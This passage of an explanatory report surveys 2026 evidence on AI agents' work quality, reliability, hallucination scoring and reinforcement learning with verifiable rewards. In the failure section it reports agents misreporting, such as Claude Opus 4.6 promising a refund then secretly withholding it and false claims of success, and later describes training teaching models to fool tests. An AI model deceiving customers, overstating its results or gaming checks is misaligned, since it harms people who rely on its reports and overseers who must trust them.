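In another respect, the test is hard on agents, because it compares their work with a finished project by a professional whose work had already passed a quality check. A second freelancer with the same brief would not always do as well, so even an adequate substitute for a human would score below 100%.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research group behind the board-game test of memory, has tried to automate some of its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centres, and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

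In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded the models' work by the standards they use for each other. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for changes if a person had submitted it.

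The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, they were good at suggesting directions for research but much worse at turning a suggestion into an experiment someone could run. They did best at programming and data analysis, and worst when they had to interpret results or pick up an unwritten standard from examples. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

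Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Fable 5.2 had recently matched or beaten professionals on two fifths of the freelance projects, so the difference between a self-contained project and an employee's work appears to be large.

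Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are a narrow sample, and Epoch's standards may be unusually strict. Epoch's staff also now use AI for some of their basic charts, a task Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow one at a time as models reach the required quality, but until then someone has to check and correct the models' work.

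### Jobs that never finish

Freelance projects and research reports end when someone hands them in, but running a shop or maintaining software goes on indefinitely, and an early mistake can cause trouble for months.

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers' messages. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A second phase later that year used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still talk the agents into bad deals.

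Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending-machine business, where every model can be given the same conditions. In the second version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. So these agents could keep a simple business going for a year but missed most of the available profit. Both models are well behind those of late 2026.

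Software can get worse through repeated changes even when each change works. SlopCodeBench, introduced by Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues in March 2026, tests this by giving an agent a programming problem in stages. At each stage the requirements grow, and the agent has to extend its earlier code. Most programming tests would miss a bad early decision as long as the first version ran, but in SlopCodeBench an agent that copies a piece of code into five places must later find and change all five.

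None of the 11 models tested completed any problem from start to finish, and the best passed about 17% of the stages. In most runs the code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few large, tangled functions. Instructions to write cleaner code gave the agents a better start, but the code still deteriorated as they extended it. These results predate the latest models, which may well do better. The underlying difficulty is that passing a test shows that code works now, but not how hard it will be to change later.

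### How agents go wrong

The failures in these trials fall into five main kinds, though a single run can include several.

Some agents lack context that anyone on site would have. In Project Vend, Claude charged $3 for cans of Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. It could not see the refrigerator. But missing information was only part of the problem, because Claude kept selling the drink at the same price after a customer told it about the free ones.

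Agents often judge quality poorly in visual work. Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model's chart held so much information that it was hard to read, while a designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The freelance projects have similar examples. In one from July, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring to hold a stone of a different shape. Its pictures were much better than those of earlier models, but up close the metal prongs that hold the stone were crude, and no jeweller's client would have accepted the design as finished.

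False reports of success are more serious because they discourage people from checking. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is one example, since a client would assume it showed the model in the accompanying file. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it to save money. The customer would have believed the matter was settled.

An agent can also stop pursuing its goal. In one run of the first version of the vending-machine test, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its stock had arrived, then could not sell it and decided to close the business. When the simulator kept charging the machine's $2 daily fee, the model treated this as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. It could have resumed selling drinks as soon as the delivery came.

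The clearest case of an unnoticed wrong assumption comes from Epoch's October test, in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so in 22% of the runs the models ran out of tokens before giving any answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these blank results as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a researcher who saw so many of them would have suspected the setup.

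Better access to files, colleagues and past decisions would help with missing context. It would help less with the other kinds of failure, because the agent often had the evidence it needed but did not use it properly. GPT-6 Astra had the blank answers in its own results, and GPT-5.5 had made the crude bathroom model itself. A second agent can catch some of these mistakes, as the critic does in the freelance test, but only if it checks the right part of the work.

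### Long jobs that agents do finish

Agents complete some very large jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations (moving a program to a new language or system) that the company's engineers could not otherwise have carried out. It also reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hinchcliffe, about 1,000 agents worked together on the formalization. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

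These jobs can be checked much more reliably than an advertisement or a bathroom design. After a migration, for example, engineers can run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic also says that the models helped its engineers with the migrations, which is a weaker claim than saying the models did the work alone.

Games also give clear feedback. Epoch tests models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that takes hundreds of decisions to win. The models play by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that, at the basic difficulty, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs by October, whereas top human players win an estimated 85%.

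Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about using AI, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considered it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. When he asked for something impressive to show readers, the model made a video in one attempt that he judged to be at an expert's level. Such an open request suits the model, since the result doesn't have to meet a client's fixed requirements. Mollick still saw the model fall well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but these weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts, and they had become harder to describe.

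AI companies have strong reasons to hand as much work as they can to AI, but people are still involved in most of it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The figure measures how engineers work, and some of them may step in out of habit or because company rules require it. Still, it shows that writing code is very different from being responsible for a change. In its September assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its own researchers and engineers in capability.

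### Agents and the standard of a professional

The claim that agents fail at most whole jobs a professional would finish was still true in November 2026, but it is weakening. Fable 5.2 would have succeeded on most of the 240 freelance projects if it had completed just 22 more. The best agent's odds of success rose from about 0.19 in July to 0.70 in November. At that rate of growth, the best agent would succeed on more than half of the projects before the end of the year, but two results are a weak basis for a forecast, and the November one comes from the model's own developer.

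Passing that mark would refute the claim for self-contained projects, which clients can describe in a brief and judge on delivery. Epoch's November result suggests that the claim would hold longer for the work of an employee, who has to decide what needs doing, notice when something looks wrong, and deal with the consequences of earlier choices.

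## Why are models that do hard things still unreliable?

By November 2026, the best agent matched a professional on about 40% of freelance projects, but a client could not tell in advance which ones it would get right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. People mentioned false answers and having to check for them.

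A model can do very well at one task and fail at another that people find easier. It can also complete a task once and then fail at it on the next attempt. Critics who call models uneven may mean either problem.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The other is predictable and always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. A company runs each task eight times.

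| Model | Average accuracy | Tasks passed eight times out of eight | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% | nearly 100% |
| Predictable | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A test that runs each task once cannot distinguish the predictable model from the erratic one. With the predictable model, the company can find the weak spots by trying each task once, give those tasks to people, and leave the rest to the model. This doesn't work with the erratic model, because it may fail at a task it has already done correctly. The erratic model will eventually solve almost any task with repeated attempts, but that makes it better only if a good verifier can pick out its successes.

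Real models fall in between. GPT-5, for example, always passed some of METR's tasks, always failed others and had mixed results on the rest.

### The same task several times

In November 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues) gave seven models 100 software tasks and five attempts at each. Engineers from the talent network Toptal wrote the tasks for codebases they knew. A typical request was about 150 words, and the engineer's own solution changed 471 lines of code. An attempt earned full credit only if it met every criterion in the engineer's grading program.

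| Model | Attempts with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |

If Opus 5.5 had had the same 26.6% chance on every task, it would have solved about 79 tasks at least once and probably none all five times. If it had been perfectly predictable, it would have solved the same 27 or so tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra was closer to being perfectly predictable. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits someone who can check several attempts, while GPT-6 Astra suits someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

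These tasks make models look less consistent than they generally are, because the researchers chose tasks that current models found hard. The best models are much more consistent on easier work. *APIFlow-Bench* (August 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that required long chains of calls to software services. Every model could solve at least 85% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts. When all five attempts had to succeed, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points below. The models' ranking therefore depended mostly on consistency.

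Other tests from 2026 fall between these two. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times, although the test had only 17 tasks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another software test, scores on the second measure were only a third to a half as high as on the first. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The variation was concentrated in certain tasks, and the score on the median task hardly changed.

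These results suggest that models are least consistent on tasks near the limit of what they can do. As models improve, these tasks become routine, and people then give the models harder ones.

Repeated attempts at a task differ partly because a model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Developers can turn this off in some models, but small differences remain because servers do the arithmetic in a slightly different order depending on how busy they are. The resulting rounding errors can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Once an agent has taken a different action, it gets a different result back, so its attempts can diverge further.

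In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models repeated 19 tasks. They usually chose the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1), but what they entered into those tools varied more (0.69). For example, an agent might always check a calendar before booking a meeting but search a different date range each time.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to answer this question. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and file-handling tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats. They also asked each model how confident it was in its work.

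To measure consistency, they took the share of successful runs on each task, *p*, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, because the formula is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A task the agent passes four times out of five scores 0.36, and one it passes three times out of five scores 0.04.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability, a score combining consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Their reliability on the customer-service tasks rose moderately.

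The design of the score accounts for some of this difference. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, higher than most other agents, because it failed consistently. Weak agents therefore start with a fairly high reliability score and have less room to improve. But this does not explain why the latest models showed no improvement on GAIA, where even the best agents had many mixed results.

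Almost all the agents coped well when tools failed or data came in a new format. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, even though their meaning stayed the same. Depending on the agent, accuracy on reworded tasks was 76% to 96% of accuracy on the originals. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to approach a problem.

Agents have become better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. If a calibrated agent says it is 80% confident on each of 100 tasks, it should complete about 80 of them. But an agent can be calibrated and still give the same 80% for every task, which doesn't help its user decide which ones to check. To test for this, researchers paired tasks an agent had completed with tasks it had failed, and counted how often it was more confident about the completed one. Guessing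 would give 50%. The agents scored between 54% and 75%, and the most accurate agent scored lowest.

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two equally accurate models can fail differently, one erratically and the other predictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that. The small losses of the leading models in APIFlow-Bench do suggest that sufficiently capable models may become reliable anyway on easier tasks. That doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether an agent can work unsupervised. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be useful to a person who reviews its work, but unsuitable for issuing refunds alone.

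Predicting an agent's failures accurately may not be enough to prevent them. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a second model that monitored an agent and intervened when it predicted a failure. This second model would have scored 94% on the pairwise test above, but its interventions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and left another's almost unchanged.

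Suppose an agent would complete 90 of 100 tasks on its own, and the critic interrupts 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, which is nine runs of each kind. If the interruptions rescue three of the failing runs and ruin six of the successful ones, the agent completes 87 tasks instead of 90. Interventions are more likely to help an agent that usually fails. On one test with a high failure rate, the critic raised success by 2.8 points.

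### Why models give false answers with confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model admits it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models often fail to admit this because of how developers train and test them. Pretraining makes some errors unavoidable. If nothing in the training text lets a model tell a person's true date of birth from a plausible false one, it will sometimes produce the false one. Later training could teach it to say it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

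Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions on a 100-question test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it leaves those 40 blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average, so a developer who selects models by their scores will favour the one that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would average only 28.

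The right penalty depends on how confident a model should be before it answers. Call that threshold *t*, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only above the threshold. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 80% requires four and 90% requires nine. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the four-point penalty to score systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The rule works only if a model can estimate *p* reasonably well, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer will still give it.

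A test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis deducts one point for each wrong answer. A model scores 100 if it answers every question correctly and zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, answered partly or declined.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results for autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68% of the total, but scored 46. The table shows what these results imply and how the two models would compare under the four-point penalty.

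| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with one-point penalty | Score with four-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about −20 |

Fable 5.1 is the better model for users who can check its answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much safer for those who can't.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%. But its score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. A model can avoid errors by declining many questions, so the hallucination rate means little without the number of correct answers.

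Progress on reducing false answers has been fast but uneven. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero on a test by Artificial Analysis (2025). The top score has since risen to 54, which understates the improvement because the firm has made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer.

A newer model can also give more false answers than the one before it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Its right answers rose by 1.8 percentage points, but the calculation used in the table shows that its wrong answers rose too. The difference between Google's models and Anthropic's suggests that the number of false answers depends a good deal on what developers train for, not only on how much a model knows.

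### Good at research mathematics, bad at counting

The clearest recent example of unevenness across tasks is a vision test. In July 2026, Zhang, Tao and colleagues asked people and models 85 questions about realistic pictures (*An Exam for Active Observers*). One task was to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Another was to follow a tangled rope from end to end and read the labels along it. The three people who took the test scored between 94.1% and 97.6%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% (three questions).

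Fable 5 had meanwhile solved 87.8% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, according to OpenAI figures that the software company Vellum reproduced. Nearly everyone can count fields, including the vast majority of people who could not solve any of those problems.

The researchers designed the pictures so that no short description would contain the answer. A person counting or tracing looks back at the picture repeatedly, whereas a model receives it once, as a fixed series of tokens. The model could in principle return to those tokens as it reasons, but the results suggest that it does so poorly. Some models stopped counting partway or guessed where a path ended without following it, and more reasoning barely helped.

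Coding agents that could write programs to analyse the pictures did better, scoring between 24.7% and 50.6%. But these programs often fail on realistic images, and an agent has to look at the picture properly to notice that its program has failed. These scores are from models released before the autumn, so current models may do better.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, shows a smaller gap of the same kind. It solved 97.6% of the same mathematics problems, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs.

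Models are also uneven within a single field. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores on the ExpertCrowd software tasks, at 67.3% and 63.7% with partial credit. But they differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with each model ahead on some of them. On one task, about cancelling jobs in a queue, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose average score was less than half of Opus 5.5's, got 75.6%. An agent that can write the code may still score zero because it broke a condition the engineer had set, such as leaving existing tests alone, and the result is just as unusable for the person who asked for the change.

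People often call this pattern jagged intelligence, a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The paper looks for a cause in a task simple enough to analyse completely. The researchers trained a network on a rule whose answer depended on several underlying sums, then tested which sums they could read from its internal activity. The network had learned to represent the sums that the rule needed, while the others had become harder to read. This incomplete version of the underlying skill explained some of its mistakes. If language models learn the same way, training that rewards only final answers may leave gaps that appear when a new task needs the missing part. That is still a guess, because the experiment used one small artificial problem.

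### Are people just as uneven?

People have odd gaps in their abilities too. A brilliant mathematician may drive badly, and tired or distracted people make mistakes in work they know well. If such unevenness is normal, critics may be holding models to a standard that no one meets.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in human scores. Models look fairly similar. In *CogBattery* (2026), one factor explained 39% of the variation among 54 models on a set of cognitive tasks, and larger models tended to score higher on it. In comparisons of particular pairs of tasks, abilities were sometimes more closely linked in people and sometimes in models.

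However, this evidence shows only whether a model that beats other models at one task also beats them at another. Suppose every model scored 80 points lower at counting fields than at algebra. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, but every model would still be extremely uneven by human standards. The vision test is more relevant because people and models answered the same questions, and people found them easy.

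Comparing a model's consistency with a person's is hard. *CogGym* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. The spread of GPT-5.2's answers was 72% of the human spread, and Claude Opus's was 10%. But people who disagree with each other may each be perfectly consistent. A fair comparison would give one person the same task several times, which is difficult because people remember their earlier attempts.

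The objection is right that perfect reliability is too high a standard, but people are uneven in familiar ways. An employer can reasonably assume that a person who writes good software can also count the fields in a photograph, and will usually ask for help when lost. Nobody can yet make similar assumptions about a model, and the Princeton results suggest that asking the model how confident it is helps only to a limited extent. A model's fixed weaknesses also appear in every copy, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

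### The verdict on reliability

Critics are still right that a model that can do a hard task will sometimes fail at it, or at an easier one. In these tests, no model came close to passing every task it could do each time the task was repeated or reworded. Up to mid-2026, accuracy rose sharply but overall reliability improved only slightly, and tests from the autumn still show large losses on difficult work.

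Two parts of the older complaint have weakened. The best models are now nearly as good over five attempts as over one on routine software work like that in APIFlow-Bench. Looking back on 2025, Marcus still listed false answers among the problems that new models had not solved, but by the following autumn some leading models gave few of them, mainly by declining to answer, as a careful person would.

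## Why did mathematics and reasoning give way first?

In March 2024 LeCun said that language models could not really reason. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems still unsolved, including this one, by the end of the year.

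Nothing as decisive has happened with robots, office work or reliability. Much of the difference probably comes from a training method that suits mathematics better than almost anything else.

### Learning from passes and fails

Because an automatic check does the marking, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets developers use far more problems than people could answer or mark themselves. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, traces its spread to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model. Almost every major developer then released a reasoning model of its own. DeepSeek's method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works like this:

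1. The model makes a group of separate attempts at one problem.
2. A verifier compares each attempt with a known answer or runs it through a set of tests. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
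5. The adjusted model makes the next group of attempts, usually at a different problem.

If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the group's average, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If two out of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each fail has −0.25. If seven out of eight pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.125 and the single fail has −0.875. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. The usual calculation, set out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

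Training reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, without identifying which steps were good, so it also reinforces any wrong turns the model later corrected. But useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so over many attempts they are reinforced the most.

### How can one bit be enough?

This looks like a very inefficient way to learn. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that a model gains about three bits of information from each token for most of pretraining. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text supply 30,000 bits. The result of an attempt of the same length supplies at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the result supplies about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost always the expected outcome.

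In December 2025 Patel cited Ord's related estimate that developers might need a million times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to get a boost comparable to a new generation of GPT. Models have since improved at mathematics much faster than that estimate would suggest, although developers were also improving other stages of training.

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) offers one explanation. Most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with any particular task. Predicting a word in the middle of a news story, for example, does not help it finish a proof. A pass or fail grade carries very little information, but all of it is about the task. Millidge calls the idea speculative, but it fits the otherwise odd observation that a model usually improves less when developers train it to predict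 every token in its successful attempts, as in pretraining, even though this gives it more information.

This explanation also fits the unevenness of current models. Pretraining covers a huge range of subjects, so improving it helps a little with everything. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve performance on the tasks it rewards while leaving performance on others unchanged or slightly worse.

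### Why a model must succeed sometimes

If every attempt in a group fails, the average is zero and so is every advantage. The weights don't change, however much computing power went into the attempts. The same happens if every attempt passes. For a problem on which each attempt has a chance p of passing, the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed results is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives this chance for groups of 64.

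| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

At a success rate of 0.01%, a developer would need about 157 groups, or 10,000 attempts, to get one success. At a rate of zero, no number of attempts is enough. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with success rates at or very near zero the "dead zone". A model trained in the ordinary way solved only about 35% of the hard problems studied in the paper, even with 16 attempts at each.

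Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on a task it never got right. The model was given a list of the connections in a map, where ten routes of ten points each led out from a centre, and had to write down the route to a given end point. They tried plain reinforcement learning and three methods meant to help when successes are rare, such as rewarding useful intermediate steps. All four worked on a much smaller map, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, but none worked on the large one. Even the rewards for intermediate steps depended on some attempt reaching the end, because the program scored each step by whether it made success more likely.

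Mixing in an equal number of easier maps, with five routes of five points, did work, and a model trained on the mixture solved about 85% of the large maps. But the easier maps had to teach a skill that the large maps also required. Maps with two routes of five points taught the model to try two routes and give up, and maps with five routes of two points taught it to look up the answer directly, neither of which helped on the large maps.

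Another remedy is to start the model partway through a correct solution. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, the training program adjusts the length of this head start to keep the success rate near a chosen target. Only the part the model writes itself affects the weights, and the model gets no head start in the final test.

Developers of large models mostly deal with the problem before reinforcement learning. Millidge explains that they add a stage after pretraining, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the behaviour they want. Ordinary web pages contain few records of someone working through a long task with tools, so developers have to supply them. Once the model succeeds occasionally, training can move on to reinforcement learning.

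Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones dependable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few processors, has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The distinction may matter less than it seems, according to an argument quoted in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete 82% of attempts. It could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes it has gained a new ability. Training would have to begin with shorter tasks, because one success in a million is too rare to learn from. The reply in the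 same discussion was that such gains will soon reach a ceiling if training only makes steps more reliable. Nobody knows where that ceiling is, but in mathematics it is evidently not low.

### What makes a skill trainable?

The procedure suggests five properties that a skill should have.

The most important requirement is a quick and correct way to check answers. Training can require hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, far too many for an expert to mark by hand. The check must be correct because, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes, the training algorithm GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. If a model never solves a programming problem but fools the tests in 1% of attempts, the training program can't distinguish this from a real success rate of 1%, and it will teach the model to fool the tests. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward rose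 for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Comparing an attempt with its group's average only makes sense if all the attempts began from the same position, so a task should be easy to restart from scratch. A mathematics problem is the same on the 64th attempt as on the first, but a customer would be affected by the 63 bad replies that came before.

In a digital setting, a developer can run thousands of attempts at once, often faster than real time, without breaking anything. One real robot arm would take more than three hours to make 64 three-minute attempts.

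Language models succeed first in fields where experts have left a written record of their work. The record helps most when it shows the reasoning and corrections as well as the finished result. Mathematics has textbooks full of worked solutions, and programmers publish both their code and the history of changes to it.

Finally, the skill should not depend on remembering earlier attempts. GRPO treats each attempt as separate and rewards it at the end. Training a model this way to get better at a job over a month would require each attempt to last a month, and a group of 64 attempts would need 64 copies of the same month, with the same colleagues and clients.

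The table compares six kinds of work on these properties. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Skill | Cheap and correct check | Free restarts | Digital setting | Record of experts at work | No memory needed between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs and problems with a known answer | Yes | Yes | Extensive | Yes |
| Coding | Mostly, but tests can miss bad design | Yes | Yes | Extensive | Mostly |
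| Unfamiliar games | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for the game itself, though developers can make similar games | Yes |
| Robot handling | In simulation; often needs a person in reality | In simulation | In simulation | Little on force and movement | Yes |
| Freelance projects | No, needs human judgement | Mostly | Mostly | Many finished products, fewer records of the work | Mostly |
| Learning on the job | No, feedback is late and unclear | No | Partly | Little | No |

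Mathematics has all of these properties and learning on the job has almost none, which matches the order in which the limits have been giving way. This match is weaker support than it seems, because anyone making such a table now already knows the results.

The AI researcher Jason Wei stated the central idea more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key, can make checking easier. A developer who invents a good check can therefore change a skill's place in the table.

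### Have models become better learners?

Patel gives a less flattering account of the same progress in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, arguing that developers have greatly expanded and improved training data without clearly making models learn from it more efficiently. On this view, reinforcement learning is mainly a way to produce data. Developers use computing power to generate many attempts, pick out the good ones with a verifier and train the model on those.

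People supply the rest of the data. Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, companies that supply expert work for training. The companies want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to prepare sample market research. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, explain their reasoning and write rubrics for marking the work. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

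Six months earlier, Patel had cited this spending as evidence that models were not about to learn on the job. If they were, there would be little point in paying for each skill beforehand. Patel also quoted Millidge's comparison with the expert systems of earlier decades, for which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs as rules. Now the specialists supply examples of their reasoning, and the model learns to imitate them.

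Even a very inefficient training method can pay for itself, because a company trains a skill once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. The disagreement is about how much of a job consists of things that only one company needs.

Patel also argues that data must be the main source of progress because open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can pay to collect a model's outputs, but they can't see the training tricks behind them. The short gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because methods also spread quickly. DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025, and by the end of the year nearly every large developer had a model of the same kind.

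Mathematics also doesn't fit well with the part of the argument about experts. Once a model can solve some problems, it writes the solutions itself, and people need to supply only more problems and a way to check the answers. Reinforcement learning also seems to do more than produce good examples. Millidge reports that training a model to predict its own successes works less well, which suggests that comparing successes with failures matters.

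Patel's argument is stronger for office skills, where checking the work usually requires an expert's rubric or example. But in both cases someone had to prepare the tasks and the marking in advance, and an employee's work often comes with neither.

### A 17-million-line proof

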